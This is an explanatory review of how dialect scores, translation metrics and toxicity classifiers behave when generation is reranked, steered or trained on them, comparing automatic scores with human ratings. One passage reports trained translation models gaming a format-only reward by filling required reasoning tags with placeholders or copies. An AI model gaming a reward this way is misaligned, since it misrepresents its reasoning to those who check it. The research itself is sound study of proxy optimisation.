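Comparisons between teams cannot isolate the effect of pushing for dialect, because the teams used different models and data. Elozeiri and colleagues come closer by having people rate the same two models with and without steering, which adds a dialect direction to a model's activations. Two speakers of each dialect scored the answers for fluency, coherence and dialect authenticity from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written each one. The raters scored 7,200 outputs in total, including those from a second, weaker steering method.

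Steering with a dialect direction raised ADI2 in all eight combinations of model and dialect. The average human rating rose in six of them. The table shows four of the eight.

| Model and dialect | ADI2, unsteered | ADI2, steered | Human rating, unsteered | Human rating, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM, Egyptian | 0.306 | 0.512 | 3.70 | 4.23 |
| ALLaM, Moroccan | 0.168 | 0.310 | 3.30 | 3.63 |
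| Fanar, Egyptian | 0.018 | 0.384 | 3.51 | 3.86 |
| Fanar, Moroccan | 0.025 | 0.410 | 3.01 | 2.66 |

Fanar's ADI2 score rose by almost the same amount in both dialects, but people found the Egyptian answers better and the Moroccan ones worse. A reader couldn't have told from ADI2 alone which answers had improved. People rated the steered Moroccan answers as more authentic, but the average rating fell because fluency and coherence dropped by more than authenticity rose.

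An automatic judge would have missed the decline that human raters found in Fanar's Moroccan answers with steering. Gemini 2.5 Flash, scoring on the same scales, gave the answers an average of 2.94 without steering and 4.06 with it.

In these ratings, a higher ADI2 usually came with better answers. However, Elozeiri and colleagues used the AI judge's scores to choose the steering strength for Egyptian and Moroccan, and did not use ADI2 to choose it for any dialect. They also steered only the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of each answer, partly to protect Fanar's Moroccan. A team that maximised ADI2 would have steered harder and probably got worse ratings.

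### How much of this is due to reranking?

The AMIYA results do not settle this, because Maastricht's system differs from MBZUAI's in its starting model, its training data and its choice of outputs. Translation was the only task that Alali and Issam trained Maastricht's model to perform on instruction. Robinson and colleagues suspect that Aladdin-FTI's model had become a translation specialist that was worse at other requests, and the same may be true of Maastricht's. Maastricht's Syrian system had the highest chrF++ of any team for translation into Syrian from both English and MSA, despite its very poor adherence.

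That explanation is also incomplete, because the Moroccan system had the same kind of training and the same reranking step, but its adherence was 1.97. Perhaps its training sentences were closer to useful answers than subtitles are, or the model was already better at Moroccan. If the Moroccan candidates were mostly sensible, reranking by ADI2 would have had few bad ones to pick.

The Saudi system also scored only 0.03 out of 100 on chrF++ for translation from Saudi into English, while the Moroccan and Syrian systems scored about 50. Almost any English text shares some letter sequences with an English reference, so the outputs were probably not in English. Alali and Issam don't explain the score. They used the same method for all three dialects, so reranking alone is unlikely to be the cause. They had only 1,000 Saudi sentence pairs, a tenth of what they used for Moroccan, and had run their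 experiments only on Syrian and Moroccan. The same problem may also have hurt the Saudi answers that people rated.

Maastricht's low chrF++ scores for translation into Saudi are weak evidence that it lost the meaning. The Saudi references from FLORES-200, the wiki text benchmark, are so close to MSA that a system can score well by hardly changing an MSA sentence. From MSA into Saudi, the unadapted Llama baseline got a chrF++ of 61.4 with an overall Saudi ADI2 of 0.9%, while Maastricht got a chrF++ of 24.2. Robinson and colleagues say that this test set practically guarantees a conflict between chrF++ and ADI2.

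The human ratings don't have that problem, but they have other weaknesses. Each dialect had only one rater, so we can't check whether another speaker would have agreed. The rater for Syrian and Palestinian comes from Jordan but lived in Syria for many years. The overview doesn't mention hiding the teams' names from the raters.

They may also have understood adherence differently. In the remarks on Moroccan, adherence partly means keeping to the dialect, but in the remarks on Egyptian, some answers in English are described as having high adherence. It is therefore risky to compare dialects or to rely on small differences within one. The largest gaps, such as 1.12 against 2.10 for adherence in Saudi, are too wide to be explained by one person's taste.

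## What happens when a model is trained on the dialect score instead?

Training on a dialect score can raise it much further than reranking does, but it can damage the model's writing in ways that reranking cannot. In the AMIYA competition, the NUS-IDS team trained a Llama model to prefer answers that a dialect classifier accepted. The trained model's ADI2 for Moroccan was 70%, against 10% for an unadapted Llama, but its chrF++ for translation from English into Moroccan was about a third of the unadapted model's.

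### Selecting and training

A reranker can only return an answer that the model has sampled. The chance that a given answer is among *n* samples is at most *n* times its chance in a single sample, so best-of-20 cannot make any answer more than 20 times as likely. If a model writes gibberish once in 10,000 answers, best-of-20 returns gibberish at most once in 500, even if the score always ranks it first. Training changes the model's weights and therefore the probability of every possible answer, so an answer that the original model would almost never write can become the trained model's usual one.

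Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-*n*, using the same reward models. When reinforcement learning had no penalty for drifting from the original model, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Best-of-*n* with 60,000 candidates gives a divergence of only 10 nats. Reinforcement learning also needed more divergence to achieve the same gain in quality. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites similar findings that best-of-*n* often gained more from the same divergence than reinforcement learning with a drift penalty.

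At equal proxy scores, however, the two methods looked similar. Reinforcement learning lagged at first but then peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-*n*. So training on a score does not have to give worse answers than reranking by it. Training is riskier mainly because it can push the score further and changes how the model answers every prompt.

### How NUS-IDS trained its models

Gollapalli and colleagues wanted pairs of answers to the same prompt, one in the requested dialect and one not. They made them in five steps:

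1. They fine-tuned one model to classify dialects and another to translate between varieties, using about 697,000 sentence pairs for the translator.
2. They inserted dialect sentences into about 24 of AL-QASIDA's prompt templates per dialect, which asked for things like a summary or a story. They also added requests to translate MSA into dialect.
3. Several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered the prompts.
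4. The classifier labelled the dialect of each answer. If it was the wrong one, the translator converted the answer into the requested dialect and the classifier checked the result.
5. The team paired answers in the right dialect ("chosen") with answers in another variety ("rejected"), which gave about 9,600 pairs.

None of these steps checked whether the chosen answer was the better reply. When the chosen answer was a translation of the rejected one, it may often have been worse, because translation can introduce mistakes and isn't meant to correct existing ones.

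The team then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. For a prompt *x* with chosen answer *y*<sub>*c*</sub> and rejected answer *y*<sub>*r*</sub>, training lowers this loss, which *NaturalFlow* (2026), a paper on speech translation, sets out:

loss = −ln σ( β [ ln(π(*y*<sub>*c*</sub>|*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>*c*</sub>|*x*)) − ln(π(*y*<sub>*r*</sub>|*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>*r*</sub>|*x*)) ] )

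Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability under the original model, and σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>). β controls how far the model may move away from the original.

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. With β = 0.1, it starts at 0.69. If the log-probability of the chosen answer rises by 5 and that of the rejected one falls by 5, the loss drops to 0.31. It drops to the same value if the chosen answer falls by 5 and the rejected one by 15. Both answers have then become less likely, so the model must be giving more probability to other texts. Gollapalli and colleagues do not report whether this happened, but it is one way DPO can lead a model to produce writing that was never preferred in training.

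### What NUS-IDS gained and lost

The team tested its models on about 50 held-out prompts per dialect. This table gives the averages before and after preference training.

| Starting model | ALDi | spBLEU | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.166 → 0.695 | 15.5 → 7.7 | 32.1 → 23.0 |
| Llama, trained to translate | 0.166 → 0.649 | 16.7 → 8.1 | 32.9 → 24.9 |
| Qwen | 0.143 → 0.419 | 10.1 → 7.8 | 33.4 → 26.5 |
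| Qwen, trained to translate | 0.244 → 0.578 | 16.7 → 10.3 | 30.2 → 23.9 |

GPT models wrote the reference answers, and the team kept those that its classifier put in the right dialect. A low score against these references does not prove that an answer is bad, but the fall in scores is still a bad sign. Because the references were in dialect, a model that switched from MSA to good dialect should have moved closer to them, but all four models moved further away.

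The official AMIYA results allow a rough comparison with the organisers' baseline, an unadapted Llama of the same size. The chrF++ scores are for translation from English into the dialect.

| Dialect | ADI2, baseline | ADI2, NUS-IDS | chrF++, baseline | chrF++, NUS-IDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moroccan | 10.2% | 70.1% | 23.9 | 8.6 |
| Egyptian | 11.1% | 62.9% | 30.3 | 11.7 |
| Palestinian | 1.9% | 12.2% | 32.4 | 12.1 |
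| Syrian | 1.3% | 10.2% | 31.6 | 11.9 |
| Saudi | 0.9% | 7.3% | 35.5 | 13.2 |

The NUS-IDS chrF++ scores are 61% to 64% lower in every dialect, whether ADI2 is 60 points higher or only 6. By comparison, reranking lowered the Maastricht system's chrF++ by about 9% in Moroccan. The two teams used different models and tests, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Gollapalli and colleagues also found lower scores after preference training when translating out of dialect, and differences in dialect wording cannot explain those results. In the competition, their better preference-trained system scored 21.3 for Egyptian into English, while the best entry scored 53.4.

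They also read a small sample of the translations. Some were reasonably good, but the models made errors with numbers, times and names. In several cases the output repeated characters endlessly. This also happened in models without preference training, so preference training cannot be the only cause.

Another failure is easier to trace to the pairs. When the models were asked to translate Egyptian into English, several outputs were in a dialect written in Latin letters. All the prompts that the team describes called for dialect, so the models had no examples in which another language was the right answer. A developer using a reranker can avoid this by switching it off for English requests. NUS-IDS trained small adapters, so it could in principle have switched those off too.

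Gollapalli and colleagues conclude that forming preference pairs by dialect alone is "inadequate" because the quality of the models' responses then declines. This is probably right, and it fits the low marks that native speakers gave the system for fluency. But the team didn't train on pairs checked for both dialect and quality, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from the missing quality check and how much from errors in their translator.

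This test used different scores for optimisation and evaluation, unlike the Maastricht test. The team chose the pairs with its own classifier, while ADI2 relies on the NADI model, so the rise in ADI2 is not circular in the same way. Some of the rise may still come from familiar prompts, since AMIYA built many of its test prompts from AL-QASIDA's templates too.

### DiaLLM's reward for dialect features

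Painter and colleagues did include meaning in their reward, though with little weight. Their classifier looks for 135 features of dialectal English, such as "me" for "my". When the target is a single variety, only the features attested there count, which leaves 20 for Australian, 30 for Northern British and 38 for Indian English. If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the classifier's probability that feature *i* is present, the dialect part of the reward is

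*D* = ln(1 + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)

and the whole reward is

*R* = 0.8*D* + 0.1*M*<sub>1</sub> + 0.1*M*<sub>2</sub>

*M*<sub>1</sub> and *M*<sub>2</sub> estimate how close the answer is in meaning to a reference answer. *M*<sub>1</sub> comes from COMET, a trained translation metric, and *M*<sub>2</sub> compares numerical representations of the two answers. The team rescaled all three parts to the same spread, so a gain of one standard deviation in *D* offsets a loss of four standard deviations in both meaning measures.

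They also tried weights of 0.50 and 0.66 for dialect, and chose 0.80 because the parts of the reward developed most steadily during training. They did not use human judgements of the outputs to set the weight. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) trains a speech model to match a speaking style, and uses a different reward design. Its reward drops to zero if errors in the spoken words pass a threshold, so that the model does not learn "expressive gibberish".

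Painter and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on answers that a rule-based program had rewritten in the target variety. They then continued with one of three methods:

- DPO trained on fixed pairs, with the rewritten answer as chosen and the standard English original as rejected. It did not use the reward.
- Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) had the model write four answers to each prompt and compared each answer's reward with the group's average. If the rewards were 1, 2, 2 and 3, training would make the last answer more likely and the first less likely.
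- Group Sequence Policy Optimisation (GSPO) worked in the same way, but adjusted its updates by the probability of the whole answer instead of each token.

Like reranking, GRPO compares several samples by a score. But GRPO also uses each comparison to update the model, which then generates the next samples.

### Did the features make the answers sound more dialectal?

GRPO reached the highest *D* of the three methods for all three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B). People did not find its answers more dialectal. Two native or near-native speakers of each variety compared Llama's answers to 25 casual prompts without knowing which version had written them. They judged only how dialectal an answer sounded, and they could call a tie. These are the results for GRPO against the fine-tuned model it started from, with counts worked out from the published percentages:

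| Variety | GRPO more dialectal | Fine-tuned more dialectal | Ties | GRPO's share of untied judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 12 | 14 | 24 | 46% |
| Indian | 12 | 10 | 28 | 55% |
| Northern British | 12 | 20 | 18 | 38% |

Of the 150 judgements, 70 were ties, which leaves too few untied ones to clearly distinguish any of these shares from 50%. The data are consistent with no effect on perceived dialect, but also with a modest gain or loss.

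In a second task, the speakers chose the most dialectal of three answers, one from each method. They chose GRPO least often for all three varieties. They chose DPO most often for Indian (50%) and Northern British (52%), and GSPO most often for Australian (36%, barely above the 33% expected from random choices). The two Indian English speakers agreed on only 12% of the prompts and the two Australian ones on 24%, both below the roughly 33% expected by chance. The ranking is therefore weakly supported, although Phi-4, the language model Painter and colleagues used as a second judge, also ranked GRPO last for every variety.

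Counts of dialect markers, made with hand-written rules instead of the reward classifier, show the same pattern for two of the models. After GRPO, Llama's answers contained 1.24 markers per 1,000 tokens, down from 1.51, and Qwen's contained 0.87, down from 2.34. For both models, these were the lowest counts of any method. The paper's introduction reports this for all three models, but GSPO had the lowest count for Gemma. The rules miss many features, and each count comes from only 25 prompts per variety.

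The reward may have risen while clear markers became rarer because *D* adds up the probabilities of individual features. In Northern British, a text with a 10% probability for each of the 30 features scores as high as one with three certain features. A model could therefore raise *D* by making many features seem slightly more likely, without using any of them. Painter and colleagues do not test this explanation. They point out that some features the underlying atlas records as occurring in a variety also occur elsewhere or sound more typical of another variety.

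The reward did not rise much, either. For Llama, *D* went from 1.54 after fine-tuning to 1.60 after GRPO, or from about 3.7 to 3.9 features per answer. People might well not notice a gain that small even if the classifier were perfect. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that raising the score can fail to make the dialect more convincing, and weaker evidence that optimizing hard for the score ruins it.

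Fine-tuning on dialect examples worked much better. Speakers found the fine-tuned Llama more dialectal than an ordinary instruction-tuned version in 84% of untied judgements for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English, but only 48% for Australian English. Nobody made these comparisons for Qwen or Gemma.

Training can also change abilities unrelated to dialect. In a separate run without a target variety, GRPO cut Llama's score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, from 45.6% to 30.7%. Qwen's score rose from 53.7% to 73.0% in the same kind of run, and the paper does not establish why.

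### Rewards that compare with a human translation

Abdulsattar and Ross (2026), in *Arabic Dialect Translation with Small LLMs*, also used GRPO, but their reward was BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation, plus a bonus for keeping to the required output format. They trained Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on travel phrases in MSA and the dialects of 25 Arab cities. They used COMET as a held-out metric.

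BLEU and COMET both rose. For English into dialect, the larger model scored 11.3 BLEU and 0.73 COMET, up from 8.8 and 0.57 for the same-sized model after fine-tuning alone. For dialect into English, it scored 34.9 BLEU and 0.79 COMET, up from 3.9 and 0.51 for the original model. Some of the gain into English came from learning to give only the translation, since the untrained models often added other text.

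A string of dialect words that doesn't translate the source will share little with the reference, so nonsense earns less under this reward. But the reward may do less to make the output dialectal. Abdulsattar and Ross did not measure dialectness, and they note that COMET gives reasonable scores to translations in MSA. Even BLEU fell for some cities. For Aswan, the larger model's score dropped from 11.9 to 8.1. Training a model to translate into dialect also required the fine-tuning stage first, and without it the larger model's BLEU reached only 2.0.

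Models could also game part of this reward. They had to write out their reasoning between two tags before translating, but the reward checked only the format, so the trained models often filled the space with a placeholder or a copy of the translation. This did not harm the translations, because nobody needed the reasoning.

The method requires a human translation for every training sentence, and most requests for advice or explanation have no single right answer to compare with. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a new family of Arabic-centred models, instead filters its synthetic dialect text. Two models translate English conversations into dialect, and a language model rates both versions for dialect accuracy, meaning and naturalness. A similar filter could have removed the NUS-IDS pairs whose chosen answer was in the right dialect but had lost the meaning. Jais 3's later reinforcement learning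 covers five tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, but not dialect.

### Does steering cause similar losses?

Steering lies between reranking and training. It changes what the model writes, so it can produce answers the model would otherwise hardly ever sample, but it doesn't change the weights and a developer can turn it off. Elozeiri and colleagues say that fluency and coherence were largely preserved, except in Fanar's Moroccan answers, but their human ratings also show smaller losses in other cases. Fluency fell in seven of the eight combinations of model and dialect, and coherence fell in six.

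| Model and dialect | Fluency (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) | Authenticity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar, Moroccan | 3.86 → 2.18 | 3.70 → 2.53 | 1.46 → 3.26 |
| Fanar, Egyptian | 4.81 → 4.28 | 4.65 → 3.87 | 1.06 → 3.42 |
| Fanar, Syrian | 4.82 → 4.41 | 4.64 → 4.08 | 1.12 → 2.37 |
| ALLaM, Moroccan | 4.32 → 3.76 | 3.15 → 3.35 | 2.44 → 3.78 |
| ALLaM, Egyptian | 4.52 → 4.44 | 3.72 → 3.94 | 2.86 → 4.32 |

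Fanar wrote almost pure MSA before steering and lost the most when steered into dialect. ALLaM already wrote some dialect and mostly lost little. This fits the idea that the loss depends on how far a method moves a model from what it already does well, but two models are not enough to establish it.

Simply asking for Egyptian Arabic in a system message raised ALLaM's ADI2 to 0.63, compared with 0.51 for steering. The AI judge rated the two sets of answers about equally, but people did not rate the answers produced with the system message.

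### What carries over to reranking?

The size of the NUS-IDS losses is weak evidence of how much a reranker would lose. Best-of-20 can't turn a rare failure into the usual answer, and it can't return a dialect reply to a request for English unless at least one of the samples is in dialect. Reranking a sound model is therefore much less risky than training on the same score.

The cause of the losses carries over to reranking, since a score that ignores meaning doesn't protect it under either method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, gives a similar warning about best-of-*n* with a flawed reward model. But a developer can't tell from training results whether a given model's most dialectal samples are also its less accurate ones.

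DiaLLM also raises doubt about whether the top-scoring candidates sound more dialectal. Its reward is built differently from ADI2, and nobody has used that reward for reranking, so its result doesn't apply directly to reranking by ADI2. A developer could check this without training anything by asking speakers of the dialect to compare top-scoring answers with random samples from the same model.

The limit on reranking is also relative to the model that writes the samples. If that model was already trained on a dialect score, its usual answers may include the faults that the score rewards, and the reranker will choose among those answers. Training can also leave a reranker with fewer useful samples to choose from. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses a loss of best-of-*n* quality at large *n* after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

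A developer can turn selection into training by fine-tuning the model on its own top-scoring outputs. Suppose the model learned to imitate its best-of-20 answers perfectly, and the developer did this for three rounds, starting each round with the newly trained model. The result would match best-of-8,000 from the original model, since 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000. Each round would select from only 20 answers at a time, but by the end an answer could be 8,000 times as likely as it was at the start.

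## What have translation metrics and toxicity filters shown about the same practice?

Choosing among candidate translations by an automatic metric has often produced translations that people rate higher. But the metric used to choose them overstates the improvement, and so do similar metrics. In some tests, the chosen translations were worse than the model's ordinary output. In a 2025 competition, the closest case to dialect reranking, the systems with the best automatic scores for Egyptian Arabic got less than 4 points out of 100 from human judges, probably because they wrote in Modern Standard Arabic.

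### How translation systems choose by a metric

Learned metrics such as COMET, BLEURT and MetricX are models trained on people's ratings of translations to predict how people would rate a new translation. They generally agree with people better than BLEU and chrF, which count overlap with a human reference translation, so researchers began to use them to choose outputs as well as to evaluate them.

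Some learned metrics need only the source sentence and the translation. Researchers call this quality estimation (QE), and returning the candidate with the highest QE score is best-of-*n*. Other learned metrics also need a reference, so systems use them for MBR decoding, in which the other candidates serve as references. Reranking by ADI2 works like QE reranking, except that ADI2 doesn't use the source sentence.

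Researchers are still extending the practice. *Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes a way to predict the quality of unfinished translations, so that a system can use the scores while translating. *Quit While You're Ahead* (2026) is about more efficient ways to generate candidates for reranking.

### When did people prefer the reranked translations?

Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022), in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, compared four ways of choosing:

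- A fixed reranker returned the candidate with the highest score on one QE metric, COMET-QE.
- A tuned reranker used a weighted sum of four QE metrics and the translation model's own log-probability. The team set the weights to maximise COMET on separate sentences that had human references.
- MBR decoding used COMET to compare the candidates.
- A two-stage method used the tuned reranker to make a shortlist and MBR decoding to choose from it.

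The baseline was beam search. People rated the translations from 1 (no overlap in meaning with the source) to 5 (perfect).

| Method | German, large model | Russian, large model | German, small model | French, small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| Fixed reranker | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Tuned reranker | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90 | 4.05 |
| MBR decoding | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79 | 4.05 |
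| Two-stage | 4.30 | 3.72 | 3.83 | 4.09 |

Only the gains of 0.10 or more are statistically significant. The small models gained most, presumably because they had more room to improve.

The fixed reranker raised COMET on all four test sets, but people rated its translations lower on all four. The drop was only 0.01 for the small German model. Its Russian translations were rated lower because they had more critical errors. Under professional-style error marking, they had 80, compared with 49 for beam search and 45 for the tuned reranker. The tuned reranker also cut major errors from 239 to 141.

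So reranking the same candidates can produce better or worse translations, depending on the selection rule. The tuned reranker probably did better because a translation had to score well on several measures, including its probability under the translation model, so a candidate that one metric scored too high could still be rejected.

### Wrong numbers and names

A learned metric can rank ordinary translations well and still give high scores to translations with serious mistakes. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) looked for such mistakes in the translations a metric selected. For each German or English sentence, they sampled 100 translations into the other language, chose one by MBR decoding with COMET, and examined the chosen translations.

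Many of the selected translations had a wrong number or name. In one source sentence, a musician called Green left a band in 1970. The translation chosen by COMET has 1980, while the one chosen by chrF++ has the right year. In such cases most of the 100 samples had the correct number, so the system had good candidates but didn't choose them.

Amrhein and Sennrich then checked the numbers in about 2,000 sentences, both with a program and by hand. The table shows the share that were actually wrong.

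| Metric used for MBR decoding | Wrong numbers |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% |

To measure how much a wrong number lowers a COMET score, the researchers changed one thing at a time in correct translations. For translations into English, replacing a whole number lowered the 2020 version's score by 0.064 on average, while replacing a noun lowered it by 0.320. Two correct human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average. A correct translation can therefore easily score lower than one with the wrong year just because its wording is less typical.

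The team retrained COMET with about 61,000 added examples that had damaged numbers or names and were given lower scores. This reduced the problem, but translations chosen with the retrained metric still had more number mismatches than those chosen with BLEU in both translation directions.

These translation models were small, and current ones make fewer such mistakes, but the lesson about selection doesn't depend on model size. A newer metric isn't necessarily safer to select by. Selecting by the 2021 version of COMET resulted in more than twice as many wrong numbers as selecting by the 2020 version, even though the 2021 version was trained on more detailed error annotations.

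### Does a different metric reveal the problem?

The obvious precaution is to choose outputs with one metric and evaluate them with another. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They call it "metric interference" when the same metric, or a related one, is used both to influence the outputs and to evaluate them.

In their main test, a 7-billion-parameter translation model produced 20 candidates per sentence, the same number as in the Maastricht system. The table shows results for English into Chinese, where the effects were strongest. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next word. CometKiwi is a QE metric from the same family as COMET.

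| How the output was chosen | chrF | COMET | CometKiwi | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 87.22 | 81.23 | 72.89 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 81.16 | 72.78 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 81.95 | 72.55 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 81.65 | 74.33 |

Each metric's scores were highest for the translations selected with that metric. Selecting translations with COMET also raised their CometKiwi scores, so a developer who used CometKiwi as an independent check would have seen an improvement. Normally, if a new system gains more than one point on COMET, people would very probably prefer it, but Pombal and colleagues warn that this rule no longer holds when the outputs were selected with COMET.

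MBR decoding with chrF as the utility metric raised chrF by only 0.22, and using BLEU instead slightly lowered BLEU. So it is not very surprising that the Maastricht team failed to raise chrF++ by selecting for it.

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) sampled 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro and used various metrics to choose among them. Human raters then marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Translations chosen with any one of eight learned metrics were generally no better than those from greedy decoding, and for some combinations of metric and language they were significantly worse.

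Raters judged the translations chosen by MetricX-QE to be worse than greedy ones, but most other learned metrics did not detect this, and six scored the chosen translations higher. Pombal and colleagues point out that most learned metrics have similar designs and training data, so a second metric may share the first one's biases.

Kovacs and colleagues cite a Chinese sentence in which a seller says a parcel hasn't gone out yet and can ship in the afternoon. Two metrics chose a translation saying the seller didn't have the item in stock. This translation reads smoothly but gives the customer the wrong reason for the delay.

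This fits a wider pattern in the ratings. Selecting by one metric tended to make translations into widely used languages more fluent, but accuracy fell in most language pairs. In Chinese user reviews translated into English, for example, selecting with MetricX lowered the fluency penalty from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the accuracy penalty from 1.23 to 2.36. German translations of user reviews were one exception, becoming more accurate.

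Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations chosen by a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues hypothesize that the difference may come from better translation models. If older models often wrote awkward sentences, choosing the most fluent candidate would have helped. A model that already writes fluently would have less to gain, and the metric's errors could outweigh the benefit. Only one rater judged each translation.

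### Combining metrics

The same study partly fixed the problem by ranking all 128 candidates on each metric and returning the one with the best average rank. A candidate that ranks first on one metric and 90th on another averages 45.5, so it loses to one that ranks 20th on both. Kovacs and colleagues think this helps because different metrics have different biases. In the stock example, the mistranslation got top scores on two metrics but lower scores on others, so the system didn't return it.

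The most successful combination included learned metrics and overlap counts such as chrF++. People rated its translations significantly better overall than those from greedy decoding, and it was the best system in five of the six language pairs. The Fernandes team's tuned reranker also combined several scores, so two separate human evaluations support combining scores.

Combining metrics only partly solves the problem, because metrics that share a bias will still outweigh the others. It can also make automatic evaluation harder, since fewer metrics remain that weren't used to select the outputs.

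Pombal and colleagues tried to correct the evaluation instead. They used translations that COMET did not choose to model how its scores relate to those of other metrics, then predicted a fairer COMET score from the other metrics. Agreement with human rankings, where 1 is perfect, was 0.8278 for the corrected score and 0.8277 for ordinary COMET. Among the strongest systems, agreement rose from 0.678 to 0.685. These improvements are very small and don't make up for a lack of human ratings.

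In the same comparison, chrF agreed with human rankings much less well, at 0.60. This matters for the Maastricht test, where chrF++ was the only held-out metric and fell by 9% on translations. In experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, the fixed reranker lowered chrF by 2% to 6%, and people liked its translations less. The three better methods changed chrF by less than 2%. By that standard, a 9% fall is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that meaning was lost.

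### The 2025 translation competition

Many teams optimise for known metrics in the yearly competition run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). In 2024, a system that used COMET for MBR decoding came first in all 11 language pairs in the automatic ranking, but not in the human one. The 2025 organisers combined five metrics to reduce such effects. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, still warned that the automatic ranking might be biased towards systems that rerank. Some teams had also used one of the judging methods as a training reward.

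*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the human results. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, had come first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one. Human evaluators rated Gemini 2.5 Pro best overall, placing it in the top group for 14 of 16 pairs. The organisers think the gap between Shy-hunyuan-MT's automatic and human rankings may be due to its training, which used a version of COMET and a language model judge to provide the reward. They saw similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or reranking.

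Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a good system in most languages. Human evaluators ranked it second for both Russian and Czech, and in 10 language pairs it was the best open system with at most 20 billion parameters. Training on metrics may well have helped it, but nobody entered a version without that training for comparison.

Egyptian Arabic was very different. The table shows seven of the systems. The best system has an overall automatic score of 1, and worse systems have higher scores. People scored translations from 0 to 100.

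| System | Overall automatic score | CometKiwi | GPT-4.1 as judge | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 0.658 | 75.0 | 3.2 |
| Wenyiil | 2.5 | 0.650 | 73.3 | 1.4 |
| Algharb | 2.7 | 0.645 | 73.9 | 3.2 |
| CommandA-WMT | 4.1 | 0.621 | 75.4 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8 | 0.552 | 84.5 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.7 | 0.534 | 84.1 | 77.0 |
| Command A | 8.6 | 0.533 | 80.0 | 74.0 |

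Across the 18 machine systems that people judged, CometKiwi and human scores have a rank correlation of about −0.8, so the metric ranked the systems almost backwards. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) instead of Egyptian, and that quality estimation (QE) metrics would probably miss this because they usually aren't told the target language. They don't say which systems did this, but human scores near zero would be expected if judges rejected anything in the wrong variety. The three Egyptian judges also agreed with one another more closely than the judges for any other language.

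The organisers told the two language models that acted as judges which language to expect. GPT-4.1's scores correlate with the human ones at about 0.7, although it was also rating its own translations. It still gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 75 points where people gave 3. The other judge, Command A, ranked Algharb first.

Optimising for metrics may not have caused the switch to MSA, since some ordinary models, such as the 8-billion-parameter Aya Expanse, also scored close to zero. But the results show that a system could write the wrong variety and still lead the automatic ranking. Of Command A and CommandA-WMT, apparently two versions of one model, the version entered in the competition had much better automatic scores but less than half the human score.

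People also evaluate the systems in the competition's next edition, WMT (2026).

### Toxicity classifiers

Unlike translation metrics, dialect and toxicity classifiers both estimate a property of the text itself. A toxicity classifier estimates whether a text is offensive or threatening. Developers have used these classifiers to steer a model's word choices during generation, and have fine-tuned models on text without toxic content.

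Both approaches can lower the toxicity score but disadvantage people who write in a minority dialect. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al., 2021) found that detoxified models became worse at understanding and continuing text in African-American English. One reason is that toxicity datasets often link the "toxic" label with that dialect and with mentions of minority groups. A classifier trained on them can give a lower score when a model avoids the dialect, whether or not the text was offensive.

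In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl and colleagues (2021) found that simple methods effectively lowered automatic toxicity scores but made models worse at text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. After strong interventions, human raters often disagreed with the classifier when it still scored an output as toxic.

Ranking can greatly amplify a small bias of this kind. Suppose a classifier gives a harmless answer a toxicity score of 0.10 in standard English and 0.15 in African-American English. A filter that blocks everything above 0.50 lets both versions through, but a reranker that returns the lowest-scoring answer always picks the standard English one.

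A dialect reranker favours dialect, so it would not reproduce this harm directly, but it could similarly disadvantage speakers whose way of writing is rare in the classifier's training data. For instance, if the NADI model's Syrian training data came mostly from young people in Damascus, best-of-20 would tend to discard equally good answers that sound like speech from Aleppo or the countryside. Nobody has tested this for ADI2.

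### What carries over to dialect scores?

Related metrics probably cause the same problem in dialect scoring. If a developer selects answers by ADI2, which relies on two MARBERT classifiers, and evaluates them with another MARBERT classifier trained on similar tweets, the second score will probably rise too, even if speakers notice no improvement.

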